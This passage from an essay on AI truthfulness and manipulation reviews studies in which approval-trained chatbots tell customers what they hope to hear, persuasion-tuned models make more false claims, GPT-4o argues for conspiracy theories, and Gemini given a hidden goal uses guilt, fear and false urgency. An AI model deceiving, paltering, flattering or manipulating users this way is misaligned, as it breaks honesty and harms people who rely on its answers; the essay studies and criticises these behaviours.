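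The homeowner may come away believing that heat pumps are a fraud. The recommender was set up only to keep her watching, so on Klenk's definition it manipulated her into watching for nineteen minutes but not into believing this. Her new belief is a side effect, like the illness of the guest who ate the peanut oil, though it may still be the more serious harm.

The example also shows how widely the definition applies. A program that picks songs by how long people keep listening is just as indifferent to reasons, but few listeners would say it manipulates them. Klenk himself sees a risk that generative AI will count as manipulative by definition, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. Requiring the influence to work by getting someone to make a mistake would exclude most playlists, but would include the scandal video when the homeowner makes the mistake of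 staying up until two to finish it.

### A chatbot trained on approval

The question of truth applies more directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot makes statements. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, the developers train a second program to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the model so its answers get higher predicted ratings.

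Suppose the model drafts two replies to a question about heating bills. One says that the saving depends on the insulation and that it can't give a figure without knowing more. The other says that most homes save a third. If raters prefer the confident reply, training makes replies of that kind more likely. When a homeowner later reads that most homes save a third, it is partly because people liked similar replies, even if nobody at the company wanted her to believe anything false.

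Training a model to win approval can still make it more truthful. A rater who can check the figure will mark down a wrong one, just as the homeowner's sister, the heating engineer, forces a cynical seller to be accurate. Klenk cites a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues in which a model trained with human ratings gave more truthful answers than GPT-3, the model it was based on. The effect should therefore depend on what raters can see when they rate an answer, and the danger is greatest when they do so before finding out whether it was right.

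### What Machine Bullshit measured

Liang and colleagues tested this kind of training with a number they call the Bullshit Index. It compares what a model "believes" with what it claims. To measure belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply. This gives a number *p* between 0 and 1 for how likely the model rates a statement to be true. The claim *y* is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Then

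Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements:

*r* = (mean *p* when *y* is 1 − mean *p* when *y* is 0) ÷ σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose three speakers each visit four houses and tell the owners how likely a heat pump is to cut their bills. Each speaker gives a probability of 0.9 at the first two houses and 0.1 at the other two.

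| Speaker | What the speaker tells the four owners | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Liar | No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |

The liar and the honest speaker differ in the sign of *r* but get the same score, as Frankfurt would expect, because both let their beliefs determine what they say.

The main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer asks which of three products has some feature, and the assistant has information that the customer can't see. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. In one, the cheapest product had the feature. In another, it didn't, and in the third, the assistant had no information either way. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which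 each model claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The middle row matches the situation of the indifferent seller, who has never looked into the bill. After training, both models told roughly four customers in five what they hoped to hear. In one example, the customer wants a television with an OLED screen. Before training, Llama-2-7b answered that the information for two of the sets didn't specify the panel type. After training, it answered that those two could offer "deeper blacks" and more vibrant colours.

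The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of the scale. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. This fits the seller better than it fits someone who is merely ignorant. But their description of the trained behaviour as "largely indifferent" is a little strong, because the facts still affected what Llama-3-8b told customers. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, down from a gap of 76 points.

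After training, customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of answers. The researchers used another AI model to look for four kinds of misleading language, and all four became more common in the shop. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%. On two other sets of questions, one covering many kinds of AI adviser and the other politics, the increases were between about 4% and 10%.

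### What the index can and can't show

The strongest part of the study is its comparison of the same models before and after training. The researchers used the same measure both times and changed only the training, which makes the result much easier to interpret than a single score.

The index is undefined for a speaker whose claims never vary, such as the seller who says "by a third" at every door, because there are no "no" answers to compare with the others. The index can also mislead when a speaker has a low standard of proof. Suppose a model's beliefs about ten houses run evenly from 5% to 95%, and it says "yes" to all but the least promising one. What it says depends entirely on what it believes, yet its index is about 0.48. That model is reckless about evidence, which is closer to Briciu's idea of bullshit than to Frankfurt's.

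The measure of belief could also be flawed. The probability a model gives in a multiple-choice test is itself output, and someone who thinks models have no beliefs won't accept it as a belief. Even someone who accepts it should expect some noise, which would lower the correlation and make a sincere model look indifferent.

These problems affect the scores that Liang and colleagues report for two OpenAI models from 2024, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. (The correlations printed beside the scores are ten times too large for the formula, apparently because of a misprint.) The scores look like almost complete indifference, but the test used only cases where the product had a known flaw. If the models recognised the flaws, their beliefs will have been low throughout, and a belief that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Liang and colleagues mention a different worry,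 that scores so close to the maximum leave no room to see whether a change of prompt makes the models more indifferent.

For manipulation, the most important limit of the Bullshit Index is that it can't detect paltering, which means misleading someone without saying anything false. A model that tells an investor about a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks believes what it says, so the statement doesn't raise its score. Yet paltering did the most damage when Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse customers' choices were when an answer contained each kind of misleading language. The estimated loss from paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed.

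They count paltering separately, which helps, but the count relies on judgement. People asked to identify these kinds of language barely agreed with one another. The AI judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. Its labels are therefore probably reliable in clear cases but much less so in borderline ones.

The study shows that training on immediate approval can weaken the link between what a model represents as true and what it tells people. It doesn't show how often this happens in the far larger models of late 2026.

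### Who is responsible

If nobody intended the homeowner to believe something false, it may seem that nobody is to blame. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that it can become unclear how to divide responsibility among a system's developers, the deployers who offer it to the public and its users. He adds that it is tempting to treat these systems' output as if a person had produced it, even when we know that no person did. Someone who feels she has been talking to a helpful colleague is less likely to ask who chose what the system was rewarded for.

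The functional reading can make this worse if people take it to mean that the chatbot is to blame. It only describes how the chatbot functions. Rigged scales overcharge customers, but we blame the grocer or whoever made the scales.

Developers choose what to reward. A developer who rewards immediate approval without checking how this affects accuracy is like Harris's roofer, who throws old material into the street without looking. Before 2025 a developer could perhaps have said that the result was a surprise, but that excuse is much weaker now that researchers have published the experiment.

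Deployers share responsibility too, because their instructions affect what a model says. Liang and colleagues gave models scenarios in which they had to serve both the user and a company with a conflicting interest. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In another scenario, the instructions told GPT-4o-mini to sell a used car with engine misfires. Its answer mentioned the misfires but also recommended the car to anyone who needed "a reliable ride at a reasonable price". A dealer who puts such an assistant on his website is responsible for what it tells customers, much as he would be for a salesman he had hired.

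Users who pass on a chatbot's answer are as responsible for it as for any other claim they make. An estate agent who pastes a chatbot's unchecked claim about heating costs into a listing tells buyers something without regard to whether it is true. We don't need a theory of machine minds to conclude that he is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's original sense.

The model is the least promising candidate for responsibility. It would need to have much more than a goal in the functional sense, and holding it responsible would not help the homeowner.

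### What concern for truth would be in a system

If indifference in a machine depends on what explains its output, then concern for truth should too. A system is concerned with truth, in this modest sense, to the extent that its answer would change if it had different facts, even when the true answer is less welcome. The simulated shop tests this by changing one fact about the product while keeping the customer and the question the same.

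Wyatt imagines asking two models for the birth year of Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved. One has learned only from medical articles, but its developers have trained it to answer every question, so it will make up a year. The other has been trained to answer only when it has relevant information, which removes the pressure to invent an answer. Concern for truth therefore includes being able to say "I don't know" without being penalized.

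*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* suggests further signs that outsiders could count, such as how often a model asks for clarification and whether it uses a correction. If you tell a model that an event took place in 1864, not 1867, it can easily thank you without using the correction. A model that is tracking the facts will change the date and anything else in its answer that depended on it.

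More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more honest. When Liang and colleagues prompted models to think step by step before answering, empty rhetoric and paltering became more common. Those models were from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

Klenk describes how designers might go further and build systems that don't manipulate. They would first define manipulation, then find out how the people affected understand it, and then turn the results into technical requirements, repeating these stages as they learn more. He leaves the requirements to later work, though his arguments rule out some that would be easy to meet.

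Filtering the text for manipulative phrases won't work, because the same words can be manipulative or innocent. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Labeling the message as machine-written isn't enough either, since people can be manipulated by influence they know about. If a health assistant reads a man's purchase history and tells him he should be ashamed of his dinner, he knows it is trying to shame him.

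Developers could also ask people to mark manipulative answers and train the model to avoid them. Klenk doubts that people spot manipulation well enough for this to be reliable, and their idea of it often differs from the philosophers'. The results from the simulated shop support his doubt, since people gave high ratings to the answers that misled them. It may be better to change when people rate the answers. In earlier work, Liang and several of the same colleagues proposed collecting feedback in hindsight, after simulating the consequences of the advice. A homeowner can judge the chatbot much better after her first winter's bill than after a pleasant conversation.

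Klenk also wants developers to keep monitoring a system after its release. An early Microsoft chatbot worked well at first but went wrong as it learned from its users.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, asks them to assert only what they believe to be true, and forbids even white lies. It allows them to influence people through evidence, demonstration and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to Klenk's ideal, because it restricts the method of influence and not the result. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to mislead users through false statements or through omissions that are meant to create a false impression. It also tells them not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own.

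Both sets of rules cover the selective seller as well as the liar, so a model with a low Bullshit Index could still break them. But a published rule shows what a company wants, while the functional reading depends on what explains the model's answers. A company could publish an excellent rule and keep rewarding the model for telling customers what they like to hear. To find out whether the truth affects the model's answers, someone would have to change a fact about the homeowner's house, leave her hopes as they were, and see whether the answer changed.

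## What happens to truth when an AI system is tuned to persuade

A company that sells heat pumps could reward its chatbot for signed contracts instead of pleasant answers. Whether this made the chatbot less truthful would depend on which messages win contracts.

### A selector that ignores truth

Suppose the company has written six messages about heat pumps, and a program predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well each will persuade a homeowner.

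| Messages | Predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 4, 5, 6 |
| Inaccurate | 3, 5, 8 |

A selector that uses only the scores sends the inaccurate message, which scores 8. If the selector first removes inaccurate messages, it sends the accurate one, which scores 6, so the company gives up two points of persuasion for accuracy. Now suppose that homeowners distrust the inaccurate message and its score drops to 5. Both selectors then send the accurate message, so the first selector's indifference to truth no longer does any harm.

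So in any single choice, ignoring truth does harm only if the best falsehood scores higher than the best truth. Average scores don't show whether it does. If the inaccurate messages scored 1, 2 and 8, their average would be below 4, compared with 5 for the accurate ones, but the first selector would still send the message that scored 8.

Falsehoods can also be selected without being more persuasive in general. Suppose the company writes three accurate and three inaccurate messages every morning, and accuracy makes no difference to how well they score. The top message will be inaccurate on about half of all days, by chance. Selecting messages without regard to truth is safe only if truth persuades clearly better than falsehood. Aristotle thought it nearly always does, and researchers have now tested this on a large scale.

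### Persuasiveness and accuracy in 77,000 conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, usually discussed it with a model for several minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Other AI models then picked out 466,769 checkable claims and rated their accuracy using web searches. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

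The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above the midpoint for accuracy. The most persuasive strategy was to give people facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and appeals to moral values moved them by less than that.

The instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate, even though it asked for high-quality facts, so the result above supports Aristotle less than it seems to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% of the time under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures in the last experiment were 72% and 82%. The March version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points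 lower.

The researchers also built a selector much like the one in the calculation. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the selector sent the one with the highest prediction, without checking whether it was true. With two open Llama models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims, by 2.2 percentage points.

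Training the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had the opposite effect on accuracy, raising it by 4.9 percentage points, with no detectable gain in persuasion. Perhaps many of those conversations came from models that were more accurate to begin with.

### Falsehoods as a by-product

The number of claims seems to explain much of this. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If we take 25 and 10 as round figures, the instruction roughly doubled the number of accurate claims a listener heard, from about 8 to 16, and roughly quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to 9.

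This could happen even if no false claim were more persuasive than a true one, because a selector that favours messages with many claims can pass on more falsehoods. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and a model that keeps adding claims will presumably run short of well-established ones before doubtful ones. The calculation leaves this out because it classes each message as either accurate or inaccurate.

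Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. One large Llama model was no more persuasive when they told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use facts. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, too, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

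The most extreme results came from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. They moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. The AI models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

All the participants were in the UK, and nearly all the results concern what they thought immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted some of them a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The models are also old, so the exact accuracy figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The mechanism could well persist in later models, which can produce claims at least as fast.

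### Debaters, fundraisers and the speed of typing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did.

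Much of the advantage came from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI systems sent almost 300 words nearly at once. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them, and limited some of the AI systems to human message length and speed. These limited systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with the debaters who had practised.

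Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This comparison is weak evidence, because a speaker who makes more claims usually also makes a larger number of accurate ones. Listeners' reports are more informative. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

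Aristotle expected people to be on their guard when they decide about their own interests. These listeners had little at stake, so they may have been less guarded. But being on guard probably wouldn't have helped them much if, like the homeowner, they couldn't check the figures.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so machines aren't necessarily less truthful persuaders than people. If listeners can't filter out falsehoods, how much truth they get depends on whoever builds and instructs the system.

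The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, an AI system raised nearly 15 pence more of each listener's £1 bonus for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When the researchers offered the same people another pound a few months later, neither the system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much those people gave.

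### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Policy opinions are rarely just true or false, so experiments on politics mostly test whether false claims help a speaker persuade. Conspiracy theories allow a sharper test because the conclusion itself is usually false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in such theories. Others have repeated the result many times. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to theories about events still in the news.

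Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shows that truth wins when someone explains it patiently. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue either for it or against it. Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and what share of the model's main factual claims were false.

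| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two rows, the model talked people into conspiracy theories about as well as it talked them out of them, so truth had no advantage on average. But with the safeguards removed, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth. 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A company that cares only about average results would still have no reason to prefer arguments for the truth.

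In the third row, an instruction works like the filter in the calculation. It barely reduced the model's persuasive effect when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, but cut it by about two-thirds when the model argued for one. We should want a filter to work this way. A speaker with a true conclusion usually has plenty of accurate things to say, and so loses little by giving up the inaccurate ones.

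Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. The researchers read a sample of them and found that the model had often begun to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when the model did argue for the theory, the instruction reduced its effect to 64% of the standard version's.

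### What a filter on sentences lets through

Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o made people believe somewhat more in theories that were nearly all false. In all three experiments, most of its claims in favour of the theories were true. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot could argue that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people, and support this by describing real cloud-seeding programmes without mentioning that their purpose is to make rain.

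This is the selective seller's method, so the calculation overstated how well the filter works. The accurate message that scored 6 might have been about a customer who halved her bill by shutting off the upstairs, and a filter that checks each sentence would have passed it.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories when told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points. So a persuasive model's truthfulness depends partly on choices its developer has already made.

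Among the three models that complied with the instruction, 41% of Claude's claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Yet Claude raised belief the most. The models differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that lies are what persuades people.

Two other results are more encouraging. After arguing for a theory, the model told people that it had misled them and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this left them believing the theory less than they had at the start, though nobody arranges for such a correction outside a laboratory. The researchers also asked people in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory. Talking people out of a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while none of the models raised that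 share by more than 9 points. People seem to be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

### Rewarding the method as well as the result

In the calculation, a filter can never make the company more persuasive, because the best of three messages can't outscore the best of all six. Training doesn't have this limit, because it changes which messages a system writes and can produce accurate ones that nobody had thought of.

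*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing beliefs misbehaved substantially more, including by making things up. It attributes this to the reward, which, as in the calculation, favoured whatever moved people most, whether the method was good or bad. Some of the fabrication came from deception, which corresponds to the liar, and some from hallucination, which corresponds to the indifferent seller.

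The same work tested several remedies. Giving the model explicit guidance about strategy, starting from a better model and rewarding good methods could together make a system both better behaved and more persuasive. If that holds up elsewhere, developers can't easily excuse a dishonest system by saying that honesty would lose them too many sales.

Rewarding a model for persuasion needn't favour falsehood. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade learned to include more information and to be better calibrated, which roughly means that its confidence matched the evidence. But its listeners were other language models, and people may be persuaded by different things.

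### Guilt, fear and false urgency

A system tuned to persuade might use falsehoods, but it could also frighten people or make them feel guilty. Google DeepMind has tested how often one of its models does this and whether it works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants formed opinions about public policies, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. Some of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro, and the others read cards that argued for one side.

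The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour the riskier fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent information or deceive anyone. They then had another AI model look for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second.

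The second figure doesn't clearly support the view that a speaker who only wants a result will drift into manipulation. Everyone who didn't talk to Gemini read cards, so we don't know how often it would have used these tactics without a goal. Some of the tactics the judge counted may also have been fair, like the honest advocate's reminder of the cold back bedroom.

The extra manipulation often made no significant difference. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In the other two areas, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures. For example, only that version beat the cards at getting people to switch supplements. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so it would be rash to generalise from any one country.

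Appeals to guilt and fear went with less change of mind, while disparaging other groups of people and raising doubts about the world went with more. These are only correlations. A model may use guilt mainly on people who have already resisted everything else. If the tactics do cause these differences, though, selection based only on results would soon eliminate guilt trips, because they don't work, but keep the smears against other groups.

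### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for a suitable moment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it in daily life. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

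After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If basic income had been on a ballot, the secret arguments would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

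The secret chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, although the researchers had added a news feature and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did get the secret argument was still only 0.068. The argument was also weak because it was made in passing, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical secret conversation, against 212 in the open one.

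This result bears on the hidden-influence view of manipulation. People rated the open chatbot's attempt to persuade them as far more obvious, yet it persuaded them far more. So noticing an attempt at persuasion isn't much protection against it, as Klenk's well-informed advertising expert found with the baby products. The experiment doesn't show that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the open conversation was also longer and stuck to the subject.

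Users of even the quiet version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or draw on slanted sources, which the researchers accept might have a larger effect. They also didn't report how accurate the arguments were, so the experiment suggests a limit on how much harm a persuasive chatbot is likely to do in ordinary use, but doesn't show whether trying to persuade makes its claims less accurate.

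### Is this a new threat to rationality?

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, considers whether we should worry about persuasive AI even if it is no more persuasive than people. That assumption was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, though AI systems have since been more persuasive than experts in text conversations. McKenna sets liars aside and looks at a more favourable case, in which a company uses AI to give people real arguments for something the company believes.

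Suppose a chatbot offers someone several good arguments against taxing the rich more heavily, and she becomes less sure that they should be. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, because she has responded to new evidence. She may have to take the chatbot's figures on trust, but people also lie and make mistakes, so she has no general reason to trust a machine less than a person.

This seems right about AI in general but less convincing about AI tuned to persuade. The same version of GPT-4o was noticeably less accurate when told to persuade people with facts, so anyone who knew that a chatbot had such an instruction should trust its figures less. Most listeners won't know. Like the seller's customer, they are mistaken about what kind of source they have, not irrational. The threat is to the information they reason from, and it has existed since Gorgias's time.

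McKenna also discusses an argument that draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person who knows only one side of a case knows little even of that. If people let machines gather and digest arguments for them, perhaps nobody will understand the important questions any more. McKenna is unsure about this, since it isn't clear why people would stop thinking for themselves. The experiments suggest a more modest worry, that someone who has read 37 claims for one side in about a quarter of an hour may feel well informed without knowing what the other side would say.

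### Arguments for hire

McKenna's own main worry is about power. An AI model will argue for eating meat and then against it, as a sophist would for a fee, without being committed to either position. McKenna doesn't think this is bad in itself, because people who have a stake in a conclusion often lie to protect it. But we all depend on others for the arguments we think with, in what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Very few companies can afford to build the leading models, and they could fill this market with arguments for whatever they favour. Even if they meant well and every argument was sound, they would still be choosing which arguments to supply.

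GPT-4o resembles the sophists in that it argued for and against conspiracy theories with equal success. The comparison fits GPT-5.2 poorly, since it mostly wouldn't argue for them. But that also supports McKenna's point about power, because OpenAI had in effect decided which side its customers could have the model argue.

The experiments count against McKenna in another way. With the selector's help, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. If tuning is this effective, many more people could enter the market than McKenna expects, and a small charity could use a persuasive model as easily as a large firm. But the selector was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of paid conversations, so entry still costs money. The eight-week experiment also showed that supplying arguments doesn't ensure that people listen to them.

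*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that within our lifetimes AI will be far more persuasive than humans, and that it may well not be reliably truthful. The evidence so far supports part of this. AI has been more persuasive than human experts, but its lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed, and most of its effect was gone within a year. Accuracy already fell in models that were only moderately persuasive, so the worry about truthfulness doesn't depend on AI far exceeding human persuasion.

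### When someone chooses facts because they work

Suppose the heat pump company now tells its chatbot to give homeowners as many facts as possible, because tests have shown that this sells the most pumps. All the facts are true and relevant to the decision to buy. It is unclear whether the company is manipulating anybody.

By Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, the company isn't manipulating homeowners, because it means to move them only by giving them reasons, and its profit motive makes no difference. On Klenk's account, it is manipulating them even if every fact it gives is correct, just as Gorin's politician manipulates her voters.

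We can ask whether the company would still have used facts if something else had sold as well. For a system like the selector that Hackenburg and colleagues built, the answer is fairly clear. It did not select for facts as such, and it sent less accurate replies when those scored higher. Klenk can reasonably say that such a system isn't designed to show people their reasons, even when it does.

It still seems strange to say that a homeowner was manipulated if she received ten true and relevant facts, understood them and bought a pump that suits her house. If manipulation also requires her to make a mistake, then nobody has manipulated her. But this defence covers fewer real conversations than it might seem to, because when nearly a third of the claims are false, as in the most persuasive conversations of 2025, many listeners will be making mistakes.

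It also depends on why a large number of claims persuades people, which nobody yet knows. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possibilities in their 2026 work. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, a homeowner who hears only true and relevant claims is responding to reasons. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That habit is sensible when a person had to find each fact, because it is hard to find thirty facts in favour of a bad idea, but it is a poor one when the speaker can produce thirty facts in a second for either side. A company that relied on it would be getting its customers to make a mistake, even if every fact on the list were true.

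An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give one group of homeowners ten relevant facts about heat pumps, and another the same ten plus twenty true but irrelevant ones. If the second group bought more pumps, the extra sales would have come from the length of the list.

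## Messages tailored to one person

A company that knows something about each homeowner can send each a tailored message, meaning one that a person or program has chosen or written for her using data about her. Plato's Socrates thought a good speaker had to adapt his speech to his listener, and good teachers and doctors do this every day. A surgeon about to operate on a violinist's hand should say more about numb fingertips than she would to a retired accountant. So tailoring isn't manipulation in itself, and something else must explain why it worries people when advertisers do it.

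### Three households and three sellers

Three households on one street have ageing gas boilers. The Khans have a new baby and a back bedroom that never gets warm. Mr Doyle, a widower on a small pension, sleeps above the yard where a heat pump's outdoor unit would go. The Larsens plan to sell their house and move abroad within two years. Three sellers, Ruth, Colin and Gareth, know all this and visit every house.

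Ruth picks the true facts that matter to each household. She tells the Khans how evenly a pump would heat the nursery overnight. She tells Mr Doyle what his bill would come to and how loud the unit would be under his window. She tells the Larsens that they would move before the savings covered the cost, so she doesn't sell them a pump.

Colin picks out each household's fears and appeals to them with true stories and figures. He tells the Khans about a family poisoned by a faulty boiler, although theirs has just passed its safety test. He tells Mr Doyle how many pensioners die in cold homes each winter, and the Larsens about a couple whose gas-heated house stood unsold for a year.

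Gareth tells three households incompatible things about the government grant for heat pumps. The Khans respond to deadlines, so he says the grant ends this month. Mr Doyle hates being hurried, so Gareth assures him it will be available for years. The Larsens distrust anything the government pays for, so he tells them there is no grant.

### Reasons and weak points

One difference between the sellers is what they use their data for. A speaker can use data about a person to learn which considerations bear on her decision, or to learn what will move her whether or not it bears on the decision. Ruth and Colin both use the fact that the Khans have a baby. Ruth infers that the temperature of the back bedroom matters, while Colin infers that the parents frighten easily. A rule against using data about children would therefore stop both of them.

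Fears can also be reasons. If the Khans' boiler had failed its test, Colin's story would have been very useful to them. A speaker can also use someone's weak point kindly. A nurse who knows that a patient panics at the sight of needles may keep the syringe out of view while she explains what the injection is for. She uses her knowledge of his fear to help him take in the explanation, while Colin uses fear without offering the Khans any good reason. So the criterion has to concern how a speaker uses the data, which an outsider often can't see.

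### Could everyone see every message?

If the neighbours compare what they were told, they will catch Gareth out, because at most one of his statements about the grant can be true. Ruth has nothing to fear, though the Larsens may not care how warm the Khans' nursery would be. Colin's stories don't contradict one another, but the neighbours may notice that he told every household a frightening one.

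This test is attractive because a journalist could apply it without knowing anybody's motives, but she would need the messages, and those may be hard to get. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) warn in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that when AI writes a different message for each person, it will be nearly impossible to reconstruct what any one viewer saw.

The test is also sometimes wrong. A physics teacher may tell beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets and tell older pupils that they don't. The lessons are incompatible, but she is simplifying, not manipulating. The test also misses the seller who says "by a third" at every door, because he gives everyone the same message.

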